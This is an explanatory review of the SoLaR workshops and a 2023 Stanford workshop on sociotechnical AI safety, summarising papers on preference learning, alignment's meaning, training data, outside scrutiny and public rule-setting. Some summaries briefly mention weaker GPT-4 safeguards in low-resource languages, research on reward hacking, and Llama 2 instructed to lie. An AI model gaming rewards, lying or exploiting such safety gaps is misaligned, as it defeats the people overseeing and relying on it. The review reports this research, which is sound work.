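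The rules for choosing a track were not entirely consistent. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) kept the 2024 definitions, under which quantitative work belonged in the technical track and position papers could go in either. But the home page put position papers in the sociotechnical track, along with experiments on human participants, which are often quantitative. Crowdwork was even harder to place. The example papers include "The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America", which had appeared at AIES. The organisers' rule of thumb was that a paper suited to AIES suited the sociotechnical track, yet crowdwork was now an ML topic.

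### Should the tracks have had separate reviewers?

In 2024 and 2025, each track had its own pool of reviewers. The case for this is that people judge unfamiliar methods badly. A reviewer who has only assessed experiments may think a paper on liability law is weak because it has no experiment to repeat and no earlier system to outperform. If such reviewers had rejected most of the papers by lawyers and philosophers, there would have been little dialogue at the workshop. Reviewers also lacked the time to learn another discipline's standards, since authors received decisions 25 days after the deadline in 2024 and 27 days after it in 2025.

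The case against is that reviewing is one of the few occasions when researchers have to read a stranger's paper closely and write a reply. SoLaR showed authors their reviews, so each review could let someone in one field explain a doubt to someone in another. Reviewers from outside a paper's field also catch different mistakes. A policy paper might assume that developers can reliably delete a dangerous skill from a model, and an engineer would know whether they can. A social scientist might notice that it is unclear what a new bias test measures, which is the kind of problem that Blodgett's paper on such tests documents.

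The tracks divided papers by method, so ethics and alignment researchers could end up reading each other's work in either one, and having separate reviewers for each track probably kept the two groups apart less than one might expect. A statistical study of gender bias and an experiment on reward hacking both belonged in the technical track, where the same person could review both. A philosopher writing about what alignment means and a lawyer writing about discrimination would both have been in the sociotechnical pool.

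The reviewing did reinforce the division between technical and non-technical researchers. This conflicted with an aim of the 2024 workshop, which NeurIPS said was meant to connect two pairs of communities, the second being "technical and policy communities". The organisers' review process was better suited to connecting the first pair.

The organisers could have had most of the benefits of both arrangements by adding a reviewer from the other track to the two or more each paper already had from its own. This reviewer would have commented without voting on acceptance, so that philosophy papers would not have been rejected for lacking experiments. This would have required many more reviewers for a one-day meeting, and volunteers were probably scarce. But a short reply from someone outside the field would have involved more exchange than a shared reading list, and authors would have had it in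 writing before they met.

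## What research was presented at SoLaR?

SoLaR accepted 156 papers over its three meetings. Most dealt with the concerns of ethics researchers or alignment researchers alone, and 13 dealt with both, on a fairly strict count. Several of those 13 were substantial. One proves that the usual way of training a chatbot on people's judgements in effect applies a voting rule to them, and the companies that use this method may not know which rule they have adopted.

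### How the papers divide

The table counts each paper once. A paper joins both groups' concerns if it deals with unequal treatment of people or with whose values count, and also with making a model behave as intended or preventing its misuse. Every other paper goes under its main subject:

- Alignment and interpretability: training models to behave as intended, explaining what happens inside them, and testing for abilities that could make them hard to control.
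- Bias and representation: how models and datasets treat or depict groups of people, including speakers of neglected languages.
- Privacy and security: leaks of personal data, attacks and defences, and ways to recognise machine-written text.
- Governance: law, policy and institutions.

The counts for 2023 and 2025 are based on the abstracts that NeurIPS and SoLaR published. The 2024 counts are rougher because they are based on the titles in NeurIPS's list.

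| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 60 | 71 | 25 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 21 | 20 | 3 |
| Bias and representation | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Privacy and security | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Governance | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Both groups' concerns | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 9 | 18 | 8 |

Alignment and interpretability was the largest named subject at both NeurIPS meetings, which is consistent with several of the organisers being alignment researchers. Joint papers made up a larger share in 2025 than before, but moving two of them to another row would remove most of the difference. The lack of governance papers that year is more striking, because the organisers still had a track for them.

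Some papers were hard to categorize. In "FairSISA", Swanand Kadhe and colleagues studied a method for making a language model forget part of its training data. The method trains several models on separate portions of the data, so a developer who has to delete some of it need not retrain them all. They found that the method can make the combined model less fair, and proposed corrections. At the same meeting, Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu presented forgetting as a way to align a model with little computation. If forgetting is an alignment technique, "FairSISA" belongs with the joint papers. The table lists it under bias because Kadhe and colleagues describe forgetting mainly as a way to remove unwanted data.

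The 2023 papers included two on bias in language models. Messi Lee, Calvin Lai and Jacob Montgomery had ChatGPT write about people from different groups, and found that it portrayed white Americans as more varied than African, Asian or Hispanic Americans. Catarina Belém and colleagues removed sentences with strongly gendered words from standard bias tests. The more than 20 models they assessed still favoured one gender in roughly 60 to 95 per cent of the remaining sentences.

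In alignment research, James Campbell, Phillip Guo and Richard Ren told the model Llama 2 to lie and traced the lying to five of its layers. They made it answer honestly by intervening on fewer than 1 per cent of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checking models that outperform people at a task by looking for contradictions, such as a chess engine giving opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. All four papers could have appeared at a workshop for a single field.

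The five joint papers of 2023 combined the fields in different ways. The best paper, by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, found that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data, which made unequal language coverage a safety problem as well. Yang Liu and colleagues surveyed how to evaluate alignment, and included fairness and resistance to misuse among their seven categories. In their measurements, better-aligned models were generally more trustworthy, but the benefit varied by category. Thomas Zollo and colleagues proposed a way to choose a prompt with statistical limits on how bad the worst answers can be and how much quality differs across users. The other two papers questioned what "human preferences" means in alignment research.

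### Preference learning as an election

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer. It fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what those scores mean when people disagree.

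The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each answer has a single value and that people choose with some random error. If answers a and b have values u(a) and u(b), the chance that someone prefers a is

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Equal values give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of one unit gives about 73 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

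Those records don't show why people chose as they did. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. They proved that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. In the paper's version, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers.

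The proof relies on the fact that, in the best fit, each answer's predicted wins against all the others add up to its wins in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by total wins. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only approximately.

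Suppose 100 people judge three answers, A, B and C. Sixty of them value A at 10, B at 4 and C at 0. The other forty value B at 5, C at 2 and A at 0.

| Answer | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Borda points | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 120 | 6.0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 140 | 4.4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 40 | 0.8 |

A gets two points from each of the sixty, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of the sixty and two from each of the forty, for a total of 140. B therefore wins, although a majority prefers A and A has the higher average value. The best-fitting scores are about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C. With these scores, the reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do.

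The result depends on C, although C is nobody's first choice. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. With C included, B overtakes A because all 100 people prefer B to C, while only 60 prefer A to C. A company could therefore change what its chatbot learns to say by changing which weak answers it includes in the comparisons.

The sixty could also make A win by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B would fall to 80 points, C would rise to 100, and A would win with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive to lie. It matters most when annotators care about the outcome and can guess how others will vote, which is probably rare among people paid by the task but less so among activists.

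B isn't obviously wrong. Everyone gets something from it, while A is worthless to forty people, and someone who cares about the worst-off might choose B on purpose. The trouble is that a company using RLHF gets this rule by default, without comparing it with any other.

In the paper's example, the rule favours a majority over people with more at stake. A company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions and asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The richer users gain a little, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Alignment and ethics researchers could both object to this, whether as a badly specified objective or as discrimination by income.

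If disagreement is just random error of the same kind for every answer, the reward model normally ranks answers by their average value, so the method does no damage. Otherwise, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the averages, because a choice doesn't show how strongly someone feels. If the sixty valued A at 5 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but A's average would drop to 3.0, below B's 4.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that using averages is also risky, since it gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

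### The remedy and its test

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version represents the range as a bell curve, and the other divides probability among a fixed set of score levels. A wide spread is a sign to the developer that the judgements behind an answer conflict.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. The new method received both halves together, without labels for the criterion used. To test whether it detected the conflict between the criteria, the researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. For the bell-curve version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness half alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness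 half alone, but only 0.53 on the two combined, which showed that the method had detected missing information in the data.

They then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25 per cent of cases. The version with score levels preferred it in 13 per cent when each answer was judged by the low end of its range. That version recognised helpful answers to harmless questions with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

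Without the pessimism, the same version chose the harmful answer in 32 per cent of cases, more often than the ordinary model did. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models, so the figures don't show how a chatbot trained with one would behave.

For ethics researchers, the larger gap is that the experiment used two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. It supports the claim that hidden context weakens safeguards, but it didn't test the problem of the poorer students. The college company would learn from a wide spread that its users disagree about the Pell Grant, but not which users disagree or whether their needs should outweigh the majority's wishes.

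Papers at the later meetings took up the same problem. Judging by their titles, two 2024 papers propose ways to learn from differing preferences, and Hannah Rose Kirk, an invited speaker that year, co-wrote one of them. In 2025 Ali Falahati and colleagues presented "The Alignment Game", about models that learn from their own earlier outputs. In each round, the model's owner and then the public select which outputs go back into the training data. According to the abstract in SoLaR's list, no process based on the Bradley–Terry model can at once be stable, preserve diversity and satisfy the values of both owner and public. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown a flaw in how one round of training combines people's judgements, while this result concerns many rounds, in which small differences in taste can build up.

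### What "alignment" means in a dataset

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) examined the word "alignment", which gave one of the two research groups its name. They borrowed the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that can unite many groups because they have no fixed meaning. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but researchers have used "alignment" to mean matching people's wants, intentions, stated preferences or idealised preferences, and some use it to mean preventing human extinction.

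People who make a dataset have to resolve the vagueness, because they must write instructions for the annotators. Kirk and colleagues identify two decisions involved in writing these instructions. The first is whether to ask about a general goal, such as which answer is better, or about named traits such as honesty. The second is whether to give annotators detailed definitions or let them interpret the words themselves. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each combination.

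| | Detailed definitions | Annotators' own interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| General goal | "Good" summaries, with guidance on what makes a summary good | A website where visitors choose the better of two chatbots' answers |
| Named traits | OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers on political bias in ChatGPT | Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness |

The top-left box is hard to keep separate, because a developer who explains in detail what "good" means has turned the general goal into a list of named traits. Kirk and colleagues admit that one of their examples there is an edge case. The distinction between the two columns is more useful because it affects how to interpret disagreement between annotators. If the developer has defined harmlessness precisely, disagreement probably comes from a misreading or a mistake, but if the developer has left the definition to the annotators,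 it is information about their values. Kirk and colleagues found both views of disagreement on a single page of an influential early paper on training language models from preferences, which called judging summaries subjective and then discussed averaging away the "noise".

This distinction also helps show when the Borda result matters. When annotators have precise definitions, their disagreement may be close to random error, and the reward model may then rank answers much as an average would. When they apply their own values, pooling their choices amounts to an election. Anthropic's dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used, relies on annotators' own values, and Kirk and colleagues note that it does not account for who the annotators were. It was therefore good for studying conflicting instructions but poor for studying conflicts between groups.

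Kirk and colleagues don't recommend any one of the four boxes, but they warn against assuming that free interpretation is democratic. The people interpreting may be a few American crowdworkers or internet users who enjoy comparing chatbots, and their values are then treated as everyone's. When a company writes the definitions, outsiders can at least read them and object.

An alignment researcher could reply that the word "alignment" is less empty than this. In one common usage, an aligned system tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is, and a system that pursued some other goal would clearly fail under any of the four approaches. Kirk and colleagues partly agree, since they expect little dispute about extremes such as threats to life, but the reply works only for those cases. If a chatbot follows its operator's wishes perfectly when answering a question about abortion, that doesn't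 settle whose wishes it should have followed.

Papers at the 2025 meeting also used "alignment" in different senses. Yuexing Hao and colleagues used it for how closely models and trainee doctors agreed on which sentences in a medical question were relevant. Jinsook Lee and colleagues used it for how closely a model's writing resembled real people's. They compared generated college admissions essays with essays from 30,000 applicants, and found that telling the model an applicant's sex, race or background did not make it write like applicants of that group. Rayane El Masri and Aaron Snoswell argued that RLHF builds in narrow moral assumptions, and proposed drawing on the ethics of care, a tradition that stresses relationships and particular circumstances over general rules.

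Keenan Samway, Rada Mihalcea and Zhijing Jin used a more definite standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They tested whether eleven models would accept limits on a right, using 1,152 machine-generated scenarios in eight languages. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than on civil and political ones. They also endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. This complicates the lesson of the 2023 best paper, because Chinese has plenty of training text, far more than Romanian. So adding data in neglected languages may not be enough to make models behave consistently.

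Even with a written standard, measuring the models' values remained a problem. The models gave noticeably different answers when they rated their agreement on a scale than when they replied in their own words, so a developer's picture of a model's values would depend on the format they chose.

### Training data as an archive

Before RLHF, a language model learns to predict text during pretraining, using an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. At the first SoLaR, Meera Desai, Abigail Jacobs and Dallas Card compared these collections to archives. They later developed the argument with Irene Pasquetto in a journal article, *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024).

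In their workshop abstract, published by NeurIPS, Desai, Jacobs and Card argue that choices about what to include are "necessarily choices about values". Developers of language models make these choices with filters, programs that discard whatever looks like poor text. A filter can't recognise quality directly, so its designers choose something measurable to stand in for it. Archivists make the same kind of decision when they judge which records are worth keeping, which they call "appraisal". They do so knowingly and within a profession that debates these choices, while an engineer may think of the filter as a cleaning tool.

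Evidence suggests that the choices have unequal effects. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their pretraining data, cites a 2021 audit of C4, a large collection of web text. The audit found that C4 disproportionately excluded text associated with minorities.

Desai and her co-authors also argue that a dataset has effects apart from those of any one model. The more developers reuse and build on it, the more legitimate it seems. Both research groups usually look for harm by testing models, so they could miss these effects. A model might pass every bias test while the dataset it was trained on continues to shape what later developers regard as normal text.

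The comparison between archives and training sets has limits. People left out of a public archive lose their place in the historical record, but many writers would be glad to be left out of a training set, for privacy or because nobody paid them. Fair representation and consent can therefore conflict. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection limited to public-domain and openly licensed text, with eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, code and books. This largely answers the complaint about copyright. It probably also favours the kinds of people who publish under open licences, which is a choice about values too.

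*Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how African American Language, the varieties of English spoken in many Black American communities, is represented in 12 openly available pretraining collections. Assessing the collections after they were built meant searching more than 16 terabytes of compressed records. The researchers could study only the public portions, and outsiders can't do even that when companies keep their training data secret.

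Judging by its abstract, the archives paper belongs to the ethics side, and the table lists it under bias and representation. It has since become more relevant to alignment. Many developers have treated alignment as something to add after pretraining, by methods such as RLHF. *What Carries Forward?* cites a 2026 experiment in which changes to pretraining still affected a model's behaviour after identical later training, although the approach also needed a further step in that later training. If the finding holds more widely, alignment researchers will need to know what was in the pretraining data as well as how the model was trained afterwards, and they would have the same reason as ethics researchers to ask companies for better records.

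### Outside scrutiny

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked how outsiders could find out whether a company's most capable models were safe. Most of the ten authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which the SoLaR organiser Alan Chan later joined. The table counts the paper under governance because its abstract is about institutions, but the full text also covers both groups' concerns, listing discrimination and surveillance alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

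The argument starts from the premise that legislators, users and campaigners cannot make good decisions about a model if they know only what its developer tells them. Developers have reasons to disclose little, as tobacco companies did when they hid evidence of harm for about fifty years. Even an honest developer will miss problems, because a language model has too many uses for one team to test.

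Scrutiny can fail too, and a failed check may be worse than none if it makes people feel safe. Anderljung and colleagues use the example of Enron, whose auditors failed to report continuing fraud, partly because they weren't independent of its managers. They set six requirements, whose initials spell ASPIRE:

- Access: outsiders need the model itself, including versions from before its safety training, and information about how the developer built it and how people use it.
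- Searching attitude: they should hunt for unknown problems as well as run standard tests. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.
- Proportionality: riskier models should get more scrutiny.
- Independence: the developer should not control the process.
- Resources: scrutineers need time, money and computing power. GPT-4 had six months of evaluation before its release, and the paper proposes that as a minimum for the leading models of the time.
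- Expertise: the team needs specialists in subjects such as biological weapons, and also people from different cultures and disciplines.

The section on independence relies on a paper co-written by Deborah Raji, one of that meeting's invited speakers. Following that paper, Anderljung and colleagues argue that a developer must give up some control over who does the checking, who pays the checkers, what they may investigate, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. If a company can forbid publication, only the company learns what the checkers found.

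Access and independence are hard to combine. Wide access makes a model easier to steal or copy, so Anderljung and colleagues recommend giving vetted people access through controlled online services. But whoever does the vetting can exclude inconvenient critics, and if that is the developer, it regains the veto that the independence requirement was meant to remove. They suggest that a third party could run the service, which would help, but that party would also need to be independent.

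Ethics researchers might have more doubts about proportionality. The paper treats a model's capability and novelty as signs of risk, and a crude program for allocating welfare payments has neither. The program would still count as risky if officials used it on many people, because the paper also considers where a system operates and how many people it affects. Whether it gets enough attention depends on how regulators weigh those factors against capability. The paper doesn't specify how to weigh them, and its title limits it to frontier models.

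In 2024 Everett Smith and Lisa Soder, two of the ten authors, continued this work at SoLaR with Patricia Paskov and Lukas Berglund, proposing a taskforce on standards for evaluating general-purpose AI. Soder also co-wrote two papers on who should be liable for the actions of AI agents, which made her a co-author of three of that year's seven governance papers.

Two papers at the 2025 meeting examined whether the tools for scrutinizing models work, though none covered the institutions for scrutiny. Rebecca Tsekanovskiy and James Hendler tested image generators before and after their developers updated them, and found that the safeguards changed quickly enough to make fixed tests obsolete. This supports the 2023 paper's case for continued scrutiny after release. Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues, including that year's invited speaker Golnoosh Farnadi, questioned the growing practice of having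 one language model grade another. Using measurement theory from the social sciences, they argued that researchers had adopted these automatic judges before establishing that the judges were valid or reliable. Outside evaluators with little money are likely to depend on such judges, so a shortage of resources could also weaken the evidence.

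## What did "sociotechnical AI safety" mean at the meetings that used the name?

SoLaR's organisers named a track "sociotechnical" and intended it for philosophy, law, policy and qualitative research. Other researchers used the phrase "sociotechnical AI safety", but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models. Lazar and Nelson (2023) pointed out that the same companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from their existing products. They called the field's technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit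 "current and potential dangers". They doubted that technical research alone could deal with potential dangers, but they did not ask anyone to stop working on them, so their argument differed from the distraction charge that Gebru and colleagues had made in March.

### The Stanford workshop

On 16 and 17 November 2023, a month before the first SoLaR, Lazar and two Stanford colleagues held a Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety at Stanford University. It was not part of a larger conference, but it brought together the same two groups. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) recorded the talks and the audience's objections in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*.

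Each of the twelve talks had a named discussant, often from another field. Stanford HAI's *November 16 Agenda* lists Alan Chan, one of SoLaR's organisers, as the discussant for Shazeda Ahmed's study of the AI safety community. Yonadav Shavit of OpenAI responded to Marie-Therese Png, who spoke about AI's dependence on labour and minerals from poorer countries. Discussants had to follow a speaker's argument closely enough to answer it in public, which few people at a SoLaR poster session had to do.

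### From omitted features to excluded people

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, a co-author of the paper on preference learning and Borda count, gave a talk called "You Can't Have AI Safety Without Inclusion". He started from a theorem about one person and one machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) had proved it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* without mentioning inclusion.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several features of the world, and more of any feature is better. Each feature has a minimum value. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point a machine can increase one feature only by reducing another. Nobody can list everything that matters, so the person gives the machine a proxy, an objective that covers only some of the features. They proved that if the machine keeps improving the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature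 ends at its minimum.

To prove this, suppose the world has settled while an omitted feature is still above its floor. The machine could reduce that feature slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy. Its score would rise, so the world had not settled. This requires no hostility towards the omitted feature, because reducing it doesn't affect the machine's score.

At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell treated each feature as something one group of people values. The designers of a system, such as one that recommends posts, measure only some groups' values. The proof still holds, so what the other groups value falls to its minimum.

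Suppose two groups share 100 units of a resource. The first gets a units and the second gets b, and their combined welfare is √a + √b, so an extra unit adds less welfare when it goes to a group that already has many.

| Units for the first group | Units for the second group | Combined welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

A system that counts only the first group's welfare moves down the table. If it starts from the top row, combined welfare rises at first, and its designers may conclude that it works. After the equal split, the second group loses more from each further unit than the first group gains, and the system stops only when the second group has nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated recommender with four features. Whichever two features they included in the proxy, overall value eventually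 fell below its starting level.

The second group had 80 units before the system started and would have been better off without it. This argument is useful to ethics researchers because it uses the same reasoning that leads many safety researchers to worry about advanced AI. It also counts against defining alignment as doing whatever the operator wants. According to the abstract in Stanford HAI's *November 17 Agenda*, Hadfield-Menell concluded that technology for aligning an agent with a single person's or organisation's values "is dangerous".

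### What the argument assumes

Some audience members questioned the assumption that the features are independent. In the example, nothing the first group receives helps the second. Suppose instead that a quarter of it does, as cleaner air might. The system still gives the first group all 100 units, but the second now has the equivalent of 25. Combined welfare is 15.0, just below the best possible 15.3. People who share a city or an economy are often connected in this way, so neglecting one group isn't always disastrous. Connections can also make things worse, for instance if the first group's gains pollute the second group's water.

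A low floor does not always mean disaster either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem about floors unsurprising and note that the final state may even be the best one available. Their proof that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad requires two more conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must have a low enough floor. In the example, the floor is zero units, so combined welfare never drops below 10. For real people, the floor depends partly on protections outside the AI system, such as rights that a court will enforce.

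The result about floors extends more easily from features to people because it does not involve the person's overall utility. It therefore applies to groups without anyone having to decide how to weigh one group's welfare against another's. The result about arbitrarily bad outcomes depends on overall utility, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left how to combine several people's preferences to future work.

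Even the result about floors offers little protection to previously excluded people once the designers include them. If the system gives the second group's welfare a tenth of the weight of the first group's, it will allocate the second group about one of the hundred units. The theorem shows what is wrong with a weight of zero, but a weight of 0.1 meets its requirement for inclusion.

Valenzuela and Harding conclude more broadly that the argument is a reason to bring underrepresented viewpoints into the AI safety community. This also assumes that a homogeneous team would tend to measure some people's welfare poorly. Such a team could in principle measure everyone's welfare well, but the assumption is plausible because people are more likely to overlook losses they would never suffer themselves.

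The paper's remedies can also apply to groups. One is to stop the machine from changing any omitted feature, which is difficult when nobody has a list of them. Another is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, which works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. For a group, this would amount to a standing right to change the objective, which a single consultation does not provide. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on a related remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises. In the example, this would require someone to stop the system at the equal split.

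### Asking people for the rules

Several speakers doubted that there was one set of human values to put into an AI system's objective. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that people's needs conflict and that choosing between them is political. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed aligning a system with the norms of the community that uses it, perhaps by training it on stories, which show how people are supposed to behave. The audience asked which members of a community would decide its norms.

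Researchers from two AI companies had tried asking people directly. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's attempt, in which 44 Americans joined eight focus groups by video. Each group consisted of women, or of Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. The researchers chose these four populations partly for their history of marginalisation and partly because they could recruit them.

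Experts on hate speech first listed themes, such as the insinuation that Latino people are in the country illegally. A language model then generated conversations on those themes, playing both a hostile user and a chatbot. The researchers selected borderline cases to start a discussion and find out where participants drew the line. They left out very toxic replies to avoid exposing participants to harmful material, and obviously harmless ones to avoid wasting their time. Participants rated each reply, discussed it with a moderator and rated it again. Two of the researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules, which outside experts checked against the comments.

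In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships. The chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user is "no longer considered underprivileged" and so is ineligible. One participant objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion, and another would have preferred it to admit that it could not tell. Comments like these led to rules against making assumptions about users.

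Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those that developers had published for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They gave each rule one or more labels. The table shows how often they used some of these labels, as a percentage of all the labels given to each set of rules.

| Type of rule | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
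| Avoid harm | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Be impartial | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 21.3 |
| Be humble | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Be factual | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Respect human rights | 11.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |

The participants' rules did not mention existential risk, while Claude's did. This is weak evidence that participants were indifferent to it, because they were discussing conversations about offensive or biased speech, and someone judging whether a reply is insulting is unlikely to bring up losing control of AI. The emphasis on impartiality may also partly result from the choice of conversations. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not write the rules themselves, and that nobody yet knew whether such rules would reduce harm better than developers' own.

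In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) went further and trained a model on the public's rules. They worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, and published the paper at FAccT, the ethics conference. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model uses it to choose between answers, and its choices replace human judgements in training. Anthropic's staff had written the company's constitution without asking the public.

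The team recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not allow matching by race. The team also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.

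To choose among the statements, software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that did. The cut-off was 0.723 because that produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

### Majorities and legitimacy

At Stanford, where Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented the project, audience members worried that requiring consensus would favour majority views. One suspected it would reinforce the model's "liberal bias". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority".

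That is only partly right. Suppose two-thirds of participants belong to one group and 98 per cent of them agree with a statement, but only 60 per cent of the other group do. Overall support is 85 per cent, yet the statement scores 0.59 and fails. If 86 per cent of each group agree, the statement scores 0.74 and passes. The method therefore protects a minority whose members vote alike on enough statements for the software to detect them as a group.

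The scoring method does not protect people who disagree with everyone else on only one point. Suppose 5 per cent of each of the two groups are deaf, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and goes into the constitution. The researchers would not have noticed, because they chose not to analyse votes by demographic group. They cited privacy and the risk of appearing to speak for particular groups.

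Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. About half the ideas in the public's version were also in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers measured social bias with a test that Samuel Bowman, one of SoLaR's first organisers, had helped to create. The test includes questions that a model doesn't have enough information to answer, to see whether it relies on stereotypes. The model with the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions, although Valenzuela and Harding describe the differences as relatively small. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics.

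On a test of political opinions, the model trained on the public's rules resembled the American public less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so judging alignment by similarity of opinion would have penalized the model for doing what they asked.

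STELA's participants also emphasised impartiality, and both teams used Anthropic's constitution for comparison. Since the teams recruited different people and questioned them differently, developers probably had underestimated how much people want impartiality. It is less clear whether the trained model followed its new rules. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow specific principles.

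Others at Stanford asked whether the companies had any right to do this. A leading AI developer had run STELA, and its researchers had written the rules. Some wanted advocacy groups to take part, and some questioned the choice of communities, asking, for example, whether to include the white working class. The speakers acknowledged doubts about whether private companies should lead democratic projects. Huang and colleagues also warn that this kind of public input doesn't extend to a company's governance and might distract from it.

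In both projects, people gave their views once and could not amend the rules later. Citizens who dislike their country's constitution can go to court, campaign or break the law in protest, and the audience wanted some equivalent for a chatbot's constitution. Such a mechanism would be closer to the theorem's second remedy, which implies a standing right to change the objective. Png added that communities can take part in decisions while the structures that harm them persist. Many participants also thought that methods such as RLHF came too late, after a model had learned the biases in its training data.

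### Safety engineering

Engineers who work on dangerous machinery have long treated safety as a property of a whole system, including the people in it. At the 2022 Machine Learning Safety Workshop, Shalaleh Rismani of the Montreal institute Mila applied these engineers' methods to social and ethical risks. Rismani later presented System Theoretic Process Analysis, a procedure for finding hazards, at Stanford.

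Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They map the control structure, meaning who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. They then look for control actions that could be unsafe and work out scenarios in which those actions would lead to a loss.

If a university ran a chatbot like the one in the scholarship conversation, the loss would be that eligible students do not apply. The aid office controls the chatbot by giving it the rules, and hears about problems through complaints. One unsafe action is for the chatbot to give a verdict before it has enough facts. Another is for the office to change the rules and update the chatbot a month late. In one scenario, students believe a wrong verdict and never complain, so the office assumes the chatbot is working properly. Staff could find this problem by regularly checking a sample of rejected enquiries,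 but a better language model would not solve it.

Rismani and colleagues adapted the procedure for machine learning. According to Stanford HAI, they tried it on image generators, linear regression and reinforcement learning, with applications in medicine and creative work. They looked at interactions between models, between products and users, and between development teams, and found social and ethical hazards as well as functional ones.

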